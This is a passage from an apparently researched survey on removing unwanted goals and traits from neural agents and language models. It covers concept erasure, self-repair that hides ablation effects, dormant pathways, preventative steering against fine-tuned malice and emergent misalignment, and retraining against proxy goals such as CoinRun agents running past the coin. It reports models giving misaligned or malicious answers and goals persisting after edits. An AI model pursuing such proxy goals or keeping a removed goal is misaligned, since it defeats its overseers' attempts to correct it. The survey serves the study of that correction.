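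None of these experiments erased a goal. Parity and bracket depth are facts about the input that Jiang trained the networks to report at every position, and the other properties describe words or people. A goal might take up many more directions than these properties, or far fewer. The zero-covariance condition and the refit test apply to any labelled property, including a goal if it can be labelled.

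Jiang's results don't apply directly to the language-model ablations that used a difference of means, such as Jalal-Kamali's. Ablating that direction makes the means equal at the ablated layer on the data used to compute the direction. If misbehaviour survives, possible reasons include information that remains in non-linear form, prompts that differ from the original data, and other routes through the network.

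LEACE, like a probe, can't detect an objective that never changes. If an agent always seeks the wall, the label "seeks the wall" is constant, so its covariance with every activation is already zero and LEACE would leave the activations unchanged.

### Testing a claimed removal

Suppose an engineer claims to have removed an agent's information about the wall. These experiments suggest the following test:

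1. Fit the edit on one set of levels and test it on others, including distinguishing inputs. Make sure that the probe reads exactly the activations that the edit changes. Jiang found that standard software for Mamba makes it easy to read one set of numbers and edit another.
2. Train new probes on the edited activations, both linear and non-linear, and test them on subsets such as levels with the coin on the left.
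3. If a new linear probe succeeds, use LEACE or delete more directions until it fails. If it never falls to chance, report the accuracy that remains.
4. Run the agent with the edit, then with several random deletions of the same size and, if possible, the same variance.
5. Check that the agent can still locate the coin and avoid hazards. Where possible, give it back the wall's position as an extra input and retrain only the later layers, to see whether that restores the old behaviour.

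If a new probe succeeds in step 2, the removal has failed, whatever the agent does. If every probe fails and the agent stops seeking the wall, while its other skills survive and random deletions have little effect, that is good evidence that the agent needed the information at that layer. If every probe fails but the agent still runs to the wall, either the probes missed something or the information is bypassing the edited activations.

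## Why does behaviour persist when goal information takes several routes?

Even an edit that clears every trace of a goal from one set of activations may not stop the behaviour, because the goal can reach the output in other ways. At least four mechanisms can be responsible:

- In recomputation, a later layer works out the information again from the input.
- With parallel pathways, several routes carry the information at once, and the edit cuts only some of them.
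- In self-repair, later components respond to the removal by changing their own output, which partly makes up for the loss.
- With an unused route, the experiment that picked out the direction worked through connections that carry nothing in ordinary runs. Removing the direction may then leave the network's normal route intact.

The architecture limits which of these can happen. The maze agent has no memory, and each block of its network reads only the output of the block before. Any information about the corner that later layers use must therefore be in the activations of every earlier block. In a language model, every layer can read from all the earlier tokens, so after an edit to the activations at one token, the model can still get the information from many other places.

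### How compensation hides an effect

Suppose an agent takes an action if its score for that action is at least 0.5. Path A contributes 1.0 to the score and path B contributes 0.2. Removing A should leave 0.2 and stop the action, but B responds by rising to 0.9:

| Situation | Path A | Path B | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Goes ahead |
| A removed, B unchanged | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Stops |
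| A removed, B responds | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Goes ahead |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | Stops |

The direct effect of A is the change we would see if everything else kept its original output, which is 1.0. The total effect is the change we actually measure when the rest of the network is free to respond:

total effect = direct effect − compensation = 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3

An experimenter who measured only the total effect would conclude that A hardly matters, although it normally supplies most of the score.

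Parallel pathways can produce the same behaviour with different scores. If B had contributed 0.6 all along and didn't change when A was removed, the score would fall by the full 1.0, from 1.6 to 0.6, and the agent would still act. To tell this case from one where B responds to the removal, we have to record the score as well as whether the agent acted.

### Self-repair in language models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer's attention heads or multilayer perceptron with the output from other prompts, then ran the rest of the model. They also measured each layer's direct effect by converting its output directly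 into a contribution to the score of the model's top answer.

In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 caused the attention heads in layer 20 to contribute more to the same answer's score. Some late perceptron layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score, the same share as in the example above. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect accounted for 92 percent of the variation in compensation between prompts.

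McGrath and colleagues can only guess at what causes self-repair in this model. It was trained without dropout (switching off random components during training), which some researchers had suspected was the cause.

The extra push from layer 20 looks like a backup taking over, while the weaker opposition from the perceptrons looks like a brake being released. In the example, path B's 0.2 could be a steady 0.9 minus a brake of 0.7 that A triggers. Removing A would then release the brake and raise B to 0.9, even though nothing had taken over A's role. Making A stronger could help distinguish a brake from a backup. If the brake is proportional to A, raising A from 1.0 to 2.0 would add only 0.3 to the score. If B is instead a backup that switches on only when A is missing, the score would rise by the full 1.0.

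Models can also partly compensate for edits smaller than replacing a whole layer, and on text other than factual prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the output of single attention heads in several model families running on ordinary text. For many heads in the later layers, the models partly made up for the loss on the tokens where the head mattered most. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes even raised the score of the correct word.

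Some of this repair needs no response from any component. Before a language model computes its output, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the division enlarges whatever is left. If S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it, the score of a token changes by

Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × Δdirect

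where Δdirect is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the original score is 20, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is then 0.02 × 20 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.11, so a 2 percent rescaling hides almost four-fifths of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. It multiplies the scores of all tokens by the same factor, so it can make a head look less important but can't by itself keep an action in first place.

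They also traced part of the repair to small sets of neurons that act as brakes, and these sets differed between prompts. For one head, they ranked the neurons by how much each one repaired on each token, and no neuron was in the top ten on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined. An engineer therefore couldn't prevent this repair just by deleting a fixed handful of neurons.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that backups might exist because an early component writes a signal that a task needs doing, and the first head able to do the task does it and clears the signal. Removing that head would leave the signal in place, so a later head would do the task. Their best evidence comes from sentences that the model should complete by repeating a name. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the usual heads read, the backups began copying the name. But other heads don't seem to take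 over when the removed head has a more basic function, such as looking up the previous token, so the explanation probably covers only some tasks.

If an agent's goals worked this way, removing the heads that act on a goal would not remove the signal to pursue it. This might be why the coding model carried out its next sub-task without 122 of the relevant heads, but parallel pathways would explain that result equally well.

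Layers also counteract each other in unedited models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution pointed partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed it, the next layer sometimes added part of what was missing, mostly in the early layers.

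They then estimated how the next layer responds to a small change Δ along particular directions. If it responds by adding λΔ, what remains afterwards is

Δ + λΔ = (1 + λ)Δ

Many of the strongest directions in a layer's contribution had a λ near −1, so the next layer cancelled them almost completely. Others had a λ near 0.5, so it amplified them. Adding or removing something along a direction with λ = −1 has little lasting effect. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be why steering often has to be very strong, but they didn't test the idea. They also used ordinary text, so we don't know whether the next layer tends to cancel goal directions.

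### Patching one layer or all of them

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues looked for redundancy in a model navigating to a goal. They gave GPT-OSS-20B pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of either the agent or the goal. No move was optimal in both grids, and the model chose an optimal move in each. They then copied activations from one run into the other at four sites: all the grid's tokens, only the squares that differed, the tokens just before the model's written reasoning, and the tokens just after it.

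Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 runs, at any site or at any of the three layers tested. Copying all the layers at once always changed it, though according to the main text this worked only at the grid tokens or the token immediately before the action. In 144 control runs, where both grids required the same move, the move stayed the same, so the copying did not simply break the model.

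Patching all layers was almost certain to succeed. Later tokens can get information about a grid square only through the activations at that square, so copying those activations at every layer is almost the same as giving the model the other grid. Patching the token just before the action is similar, because its last-layer activations determine what the model writes next. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if the input can affect the output only through a particular set of activations, copying the whole set has exactly the same effect as changing the input. The result therefore confirms that the patching worked but reveals little about how the model chooses its move.

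The same rule limits what we can conclude from the 456 failures. The input has to pass through the full set of tokens at each layer, so if the two runs matched token by token, copying layer 15 at every token would have to change the move. The failed attempts copied one layer at only some of the tokens. Arghal and colleagues interpret the failures as a sign that the information is distributed across layers, but other tokens may already have taken in the grid by layer 7. After the reasoning, the model has usually settled on a move and may be able to read it from its own text.

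The failures therefore show that the information doesn't depend on any one tested site at a single tested layer, but not whether the model recomputed it, had parallel copies or repaired the damage. Copying one layer's activations at a growing number of tokens would show where the remaining routes run. Even then, we would learn only how information about a target travels. Every patch changed where the goal or the agent was, so none tested what makes the model head for the goal.

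### Directions that work through an unused route

An edit along a direction can produce exactly the expected behaviour even if the network never uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that has three hidden activations. For an input x, they can be written as

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first activation varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second can affect the output but is always 0, so the pathway through it is dormant. Only the third carries x to the output.

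Now take the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which doesn't include the third activation at all. The table shows what happens when we run the network on the input 1 and copy in parts of the activations for the input 3:

| What we copy | h after the edit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The component along v | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| h₁ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |

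Patching along v works as well as patching h₃. The difference in h₁ determines how far the patch moves along v, and half of that movement is in h₂, which activates the dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues propose two checks. One is to remove the part of v that doesn't affect the output, here h₁, and patch again. If the effect disappears, as it does here, the direction probably worked through a dormant pathway. The other is to compare how much the activations vary along that part and along the rest of v.

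Ablating v can mislead in two ways. On the input 3, it changes h from (3, 0, 3) to (1.5, −1.5, 3), and the output falls to 0. The information seems to be deleted, but h₃ still contains it and h₂ cancels its effect on the output. If the network instead sets negative values of h₂ to zero before computing the output, ablation leaves the output at 3, even though patching along v still raises it from 1 to 3. The maze agent's top-right vector, which worked when added but not when subtracted, might be an example of this second problem, but nobody has checked.

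Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Wu and colleagues dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation of a case that Makelov and colleagues found in a real model. Such cases are hard to interpret partly because a useful direction can have the same geometry as one that relies on a dormant pathway. Suppose that changing the input moves the activations by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of both activations. Copying the whole change raises the output by 1. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.21. Most of that effect comes from the first activation, which the network uses to respond to the input, but some comes from the second, which the input never changes. If the output depended only on the second activation, copying the whole change would do nothing, while copying the component along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) would still raise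 the output by 0.5. Real cases could fall anywhere between these two.

Tanyel and Ayvaz looked for such effects in six small language models by training directions to change the model's answer as much as possible when patched. They compared each trained direction with a patch of the whole residual stream at the same place. When one model processed a film review, patching the whole residual stream at the verb in layer 10 produced 9 percent of the effect of changing the review itself, while patching only the trained direction produced 86 percent.

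Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 18,221 places, and the trained direction had a larger effect than the whole patch at about 90 percent of them. At 4,300 places, the direction changed the answer even though the whole patch had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4 percent. Whole patches can also miss a place that the network uses if other places carry the same information. To account for this, Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched each place together with one other region of the sentence in the same layer, but this could still miss information that has three or more copies.

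Much of the excess came from how models are trained to find directions. Changing only the training objective, so that it no longer rewarded ever larger effects, removed most of the excess. A difference of means doesn't have this bias, because it isn't fitted to the effect of an intervention.

### Why finding the information doesn't show where to edit

Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found a similar mismatch for facts. Researchers often locate a fact with causal tracing, which corrupts the input and checks which restored activations bring back the right answer. ROME and MEMIT, two established methods for rewriting facts, change weights in early to middle layers and work well, although causal tracing often locates facts in other layers. Across several models, datasets, editing methods and ways of locating facts, the success of an edit was essentially unrelated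 to where the localization method had located the fact.

In the two-path example, subtracting 0.8 from the final score would stop the action without changing A or B, so the edit's success wouldn't show where the information was. To work, an edit only has to be made somewhere that can influence the output. Rewriting a fact can succeed through one route if the new signal outweighs the rest, but deleting a goal means dealing with every route that can still produce the behaviour. This could also help explain why adding a direction has so often worked better than removing one.

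Later results are consistent with this. In the robot model π0.5, the layers where Grant and colleagues could change the task were not the layers where the task was easiest to read. Tanyel and Ayvaz could use their directions to change an answer from places that normally passed on almost nothing. But editing weights to install a new fact is a different operation from ablation, and neither later study tested whether locating a goal helps to delete it.

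### Telling the mechanisms apart in an agent

Very little of this evidence concerns goals. McGrath and colleagues and Hase and colleagues studied factual recall. Rushing and Nanda and Patrawala and colleagues used ordinary text, and most of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks were about grammar. Only Arghal and colleagues tested an agent, and they didn't measure self-repair.

Factual recall may be a poor guide to goals, because a model needs a fact for one answer, while a goal influences a long series of actions. An edit that blocks the wrong move on 70 percent of steps might look successful on a single answer, but an agent that tries again at every step could still reach the wrong place a little later.

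To find out which mechanism is at work, researchers could remove one route, record the agent's score for each action, and check what happens in the rest of the network:

| Mechanism | What happens when one route is removed | A follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | New probes fail at the edited place but succeed there a few layers later | Stop the later layers from reading the input, which should end the behaviour |
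| Parallel pathways | Other components keep their output, and the score falls by the full direct effect | Remove the other routes too, which should end the behaviour |
| Self-repair | Other components change their output, and the score falls by less than the direct effect | Hold those components at their original output, which should end the behaviour |
| Unused route | The normal route still carries the information | Take the part that the output can't read out of the direction and patch along the rest, which should have little effect |

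In the compensation example, holding B at 0.2 while removing A would stop the action. With parallel pathways of 1.0 and 0.6, holding B at its original output would make no difference. The final rescaling must also be held fixed, because changes in it could be mistaken for self-repair. A single test is unlikely to settle the question, because more than one mechanism may operate at once and holding a component at its old output can put the network in a state that never occurs naturally.

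The choice of score matters for a model like GPT-OSS-20B, which gives its chosen action a probability close to 1 after its written reasoning. A patch could weaken the preference considerably without changing that probability much or altering the move. Measuring the difference between the actions' scores before the softmax would show whether the 456 single-layer patches had no effect or an effect too small to change the move.

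## What works when ablating one direction is not enough?

An engineer can also erase a concept at every layer, interfere with training so that the network never learns it, edit the weights, or change the training data. These approaches differ in whether they remove the wrong behaviour on inputs that distinguish the wrong goal from the intended one, how much competence the network loses, and what the engineer has to know beforehand.

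### Erasing a concept at every layer

Later layers can recompute information that an edit has removed from one layer. Concept scrubbing, a method from *LEACE*, tries to prevent this by applying a separate LEACE eraser to the input of every layer. Belrose and colleagues fit an eraser to the first layer's input, apply it, and run the layer on the edited activations. They then fit a new eraser to that layer's output and repeat the process through the last layer.

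The order of fitting and editing matters because each edit changes the activations that follow. Suppose a property y is 0 or 1, equally often. One layer has two activations, a and b. Activation a equals y. Activation b is 0 when y is 0, and −1 or 1, equally often, when y is 1. The next layer computes c = |b| − a, which is always 0, so an eraser fitted to c in the unedited network would do nothing. But erasing y from the first layer sets a to its mean, 0.5, and leaves b unchanged. Now c is −0.5 when y is 0 and 0.5 when y is 1, so a linear probe can read y perfectly. An eraser fitted to c after the first edit would remove this information about y.

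Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from seven language models and measured how well the models still predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). The table shows four of the models, with a baseline that ignores context and uses only the frequency of each token:

| Model | No edit | Random directions erased | Part of speech scrubbed | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
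| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The scrubbed Pythia models in the table predicted text worse than the baseline. Some of the damage depends on the erasure method, since an older one raised LLaMA 7B's score to 3.24.

Scrubbing a goal might harm a language model's performance much less than scrubbing grammar, because the model uses grammar for almost every word. Nobody seems to have tried it, and Belrose and colleagues say the method still needs testing on narrower concepts, with checks on behaviour. The closest test is probably Jalal-Kamali's ablation of one direction at all 80 layers, after which some derailments still occurred. Like a single LEACE edit, scrubbing needs labelled examples in which the unwanted goal varies separately from the intended one.

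### Ablating the concept during fine-tuning

Erasing a concept after training requires finding every copy that the network has learned to use. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues proposed ablating the concept during fine-tuning instead, so that the network doesn't learn to rely on it.

The coin and wall example shows why this should work. Suppose the agent runs right if its score is positive and left if it is negative, where

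score = w_c c + w_r r

Here c and r give the directions of the coin and the wall, and both weights start at 0. Training changes each weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies. On the training levels c and r are always equal, so the two weights grow together, say to 1 each. The score on the distinguishing input (1, −1) is then 0. If the engineer ablates r during training, w_r always multiplies 0, so it stays at 0, and w_c has to grow to 2 to give the same score on the training levels. When the engineer stops ablating r after training, the distinguishing input gives a score of 2, which sends the agent to the coin.

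The engineer has to know the separate direction for r, because ablating (1, 1) would leave the agent nothing to learn from. The method also prevents new learning but doesn't undo earlier learning, so if w_r were 1 before fine-tuning, it would still be 1 afterwards.

Nadaf reports that Casademunt and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold. They found the directions they used by comparing a model before and after harmful fine-tuning, so they first had to train a misaligned model. Nadaf avoided this by using the persona subspace extracted from the original model. Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 to 0 percent and made the answers more coherent. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5 percent.

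But the model no longer gave the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0. This doesn't harm the user, but it makes the result harder to interpret, because the edit may have stopped the model from learning to portray a bad adviser at all. A harmless fine-tune with the same subspace removed kept its full score. However, Nadaf points out that he measured the narrow behaviour with the same alignment ratings, so anything that made all the answers look better would have lowered the harmful model's score.

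A better test is whether the model can still learn something useful from the same data. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on nine tasks in which each training set showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one task, every answer was in French and gave dangerous advice about extreme sports, and the model was supposed to learn only the French. On average, ablation during fine-tuning was worse than the best methods at keeping the wanted trait while suppressing the unwanted one. The results varied a lot between tasks and the confidence intervals were wide, so the ranking could change on other tasks.

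### Steering towards the unwanted trait

Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed preventative steering, which uses persona vectors, the difference-of-means vectors for character traits. To keep a model from learning a trait, they add that trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards.

A simple model explains why this could work. Let a be the amount of the trait in the model's own activations and ε the amount added by steering. If the training data call for a total of t, training reduces the error

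(a + ε − t)²

and ends with a = t − ε. Suppose t is 3 and a starts at 0. Without steering, a rises to 3 and the model acquires the trait. With ε = 3, the steering vector already supplies everything the data call for, so a stays at 0. With ε = 5 there is too much of the trait, and training lowers a to −2 to compensate. Steering away from the trait, with ε = −2, would make things worse by raising a to 5. Drake and Eberstadt found such a backfire. According to Nadaf, steering away from the misalignment direction during training raised misaligned answers from 24 to 51 percent, though they trained only one model per condition.

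Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested preventative steering by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers. Another language model scored the results for "evil" from 0 to 100:

| Steering strength ε | "Evil" score after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 |
| 1 | 63.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 |
| 9 | 2.8 |

A random vector of the same length barely helped. With ε = 2, the trained model's own activations contained less of the evil direction than the original model's, as the formula predicts when steering supplies too much. Unlike ablation in the coin example, preventative steering can also reduce a trait that a model already has. When the researchers kept training an already malicious model on malicious answers, its final score was 61 points lower with steering than without.

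The model's error on the training data was lowest at ε = 0.75. According to the formula, this would be the amount needed to fit the data, and any higher ε should prevent the trait completely. But the score at ε = 1 was still 63.3, so the trait must also depend on something other than the amount of this one direction.

Another experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Without steering, the researchers removed the part of the training signal that would have moved the activations along the evil direction. The model still learned the trait, scoring 89.6 instead of 90.0. Reversing that part of the signal, so that it always pushed away from the trait, reduced the score to 0.5 after one pass through the data, but longer training made the model incoherent. Nadaf similarly found no benefit from preventing weight changes along his persona subspace. In both cases, later layers could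 still use the concept because it remained in the activations. Likewise, in the coin example, w_r would keep growing even if training could no longer change r, because its growth depends only on r being present.

Preventative steering also has drawbacks. When the malicious answers were also in capital letters, a model trained without steering wrote 99.4 percent of its text in capitals, compared with 50.8 percent at ε = 2. At ε = 3 and above, the method blocked malice almost completely, but it also blocked the capitals. It doesn't work for every trait, and the score for making up facts fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) also points out that the original work didn't check how the method affects a model's refusal of harmful requests.

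Riché and colleagues found that preventative steering was among the better existing methods they compared. Their own method, inoculation adapters, applies the same idea to weights and did somewhat better on average. They train a small set of extra weights to produce the unwanted trait, attach them while the model learns the task, and then discard them. This doesn't require a direction, but it does require separate data that show the unwanted trait on its own.

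All these experiments started from a language model that already had some representation of malice or recklessness. A CoinRun agent trained from random weights may have no direction for the wall until it starts learning the game, and by then it may already rely on that direction. The engineer would have to find the direction early in training and keep updating it as the network changed.

### Transplanting weights

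The Craftax researchers found probe directions that didn't control their agent, so they edited its weights instead. *Searching for Goals* describes the procedure:

1. Train a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one only for killing cows, and penalise large changes to the weights.
2. Rank the weights by how much they changed.
3. Copy only the most-changed weights into the original agent.
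4. Measure how much of the new reward the agent earns over 1,000 episodes.

Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original agent do as well as the retrained copy.

This could mean that a small set of weights determines the agent's goal, or that the transplants strengthened habits it already had. Suppose the agent attacks when next to a cow, with strength 1, and gathers wood when next to a tree, with strength 2. Raising the first strength to 3 would make it kill more cows without giving it any ability to work out how to reach a distant one. Such a change might need very few weights. The new rewards were all for things useful in the ordinary game, so the agent probably already had habits for all of them.

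*Searching for Goals* leans towards this explanation. Different rewards seemed to involve different sets of weights, and there was no common set that could be redirected towards any goal. To test this, researchers could reward something that the agent had never had a reason to do, or put the cows where it could reach them only through an unfamiliar series of steps. If the transplants worked only by strengthening habits, they should fail in these tests.

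The experiment also measured only what the agent gained, so we don't know whether an agent with the cow-killing weights could still do everything else in the game, or whether a transplant could stop it from pursuing an unwanted goal. The method still needs a suitable reward, because the engineer has to retrain a copy first. A small transplant might disturb fewer other skills than using the whole retrained copy, but that would need testing.

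Nadaf had less success removing misalignment from the weights directly. In one attempt, he subtracted the persona component from the weight changes that fine-tuning had made. That component accounted for only 0.3 percent of the changes, and subtracting it didn't reduce misalignment. In another, he removed the persona subspace from the weights that write to the residual stream. When he extracted the subspace again from the edited model, about 97 percent of it lay within the subspace he had removed. These attempts all translated activation directions into weights in a similar way, so a different translation might work better.

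### Moving the coin

The most direct remedy is to change the training data so that the intended goal and the proxy require different behavior. Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. When just 2 percent of levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents were much less likely to run past the coin in new levels, and larger shares reduced this behavior further.

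Randomizing the goal's position in 2% of training levels isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also varied the size of the region where the maze agent found cheese in training. Larger regions helped, but the agent kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large, perhaps because the top right was still a good first guess.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why rare distinguishing levels can have too little influence. Suppose an agent that always follows the proxy earns the full reward of 1 on ordinary levels and 0 on distinguishing levels, which make up a share α of the training set. Its average reward is then 1 − α. If training stops once the average reward is within ε of the best possible, this agent counts as fully trained whenever α is no larger than ε. The paper's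 theorem shows only that this outcome is possible.

They propose choosing levels by regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent actually gets:

regret = best possible reward − agent's reward

A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on them. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret only when the coin has moved, so the adversary will pick those levels however rare they are. The researchers prove that this works if the adversary finds the levels with the highest regret and the agent learns to minimize its regret on them. A perfect agent that can see the whole level has zero regret everywhere, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore an average regret of at most ε on any mixture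 of levels it meets later.

The experiments used three maze games. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner. Ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner until about 10 percent of the levels were distinguishing, meaning the cheese was somewhere else. Every regret-based method tested succeeded in that game with 1 percent. The best version succeeded in all three games with as little as 0.001 percent, the smallest nonzero share tested.

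That version calculated the best possible reward for each level exactly, which engineers usually can't do. The alternative is to estimate it as the highest reward the agent has earned on the level. In a game where the agent collects keys to open chests, this estimate made one of the regret-based methods do worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent rarely earned a high reward on them by chance, and the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done. The adversary also can't choose distinguishing levels it never encounters, so when the training set had none, the method worked only if the adversary could create them by editing other levels.

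### Does retraining make directions unnecessary?

If moving a few coins fixes the agent, it is reasonable to ask why anyone should look for its goal inside the network. Of the four approaches, changing the levels has the best evidence for correcting an agent's goal:

| Approach | Corrected an agent's wrong goal? | Known cost | What the engineer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing every layer | Not tested | Severe for part of speech | Labelled examples of the concept |
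| Intervening during fine-tuning | Not tested, but reduced harmful answers | Can block useful learning | A direction or examples for the unwanted trait |
| Transplanting weights | Not tested, but added new behaviour | Not measured | A suitable reward and a retrained copy |
| Changing the levels | Yes, in simple games | More training | Distinguishing levels with the right reward |

Regret-based training doesn't require the engineer to know what the proxy is. This weakens the usual objection to retraining, that the engineer must either know the proxy or be able to generate inputs that distinguish it from the intended goal. But someone still has to provide a range of levels that includes distinguishing ones, and a reward that is correct on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases.

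Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to do without the reward. Their agent first trained on ordinary levels, then explored 50 levels with moved coins and no reward. From these, their algorithm produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and going to the right. A person chose between two pictures illustrating them, and the agent trained a little further on the chosen goal. It then reached the coin in 71.7 percent of new levels, compared with 59.1 percent for a standard agent and 55.5 percent for a simple policy of always moving right. This is a modest gain from a single human choice. The algorithm is proprietary, so others can't easily check the result, and some of the researchers work for the company that owns it. The method also still requires levels that distinguish the two goals, though not their rewards.

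Finding directions, like training, often requires levels that distinguish between the possible goals. Someone who has such levels and can reward the agent correctly on them might as well train the agent on them. Directions have a clearer advantage over training when an engineer can describe an unwanted trait, as Nadaf did, but can't create the situations in which it would matter.

Retraining can also leave an old goal partly in place, as it did in Brown and Young's agents. Riché and colleagues found something similar when they told models during training to show the unwanted trait and then removed the instruction. The models usually behaved well afterwards, but prompts that resembled or contradicted the instruction could bring the trait back. Engineers therefore still need to check what remains of the old goal after retraining an agent. A probe for that goal could help if they refit it to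 the retrained network.
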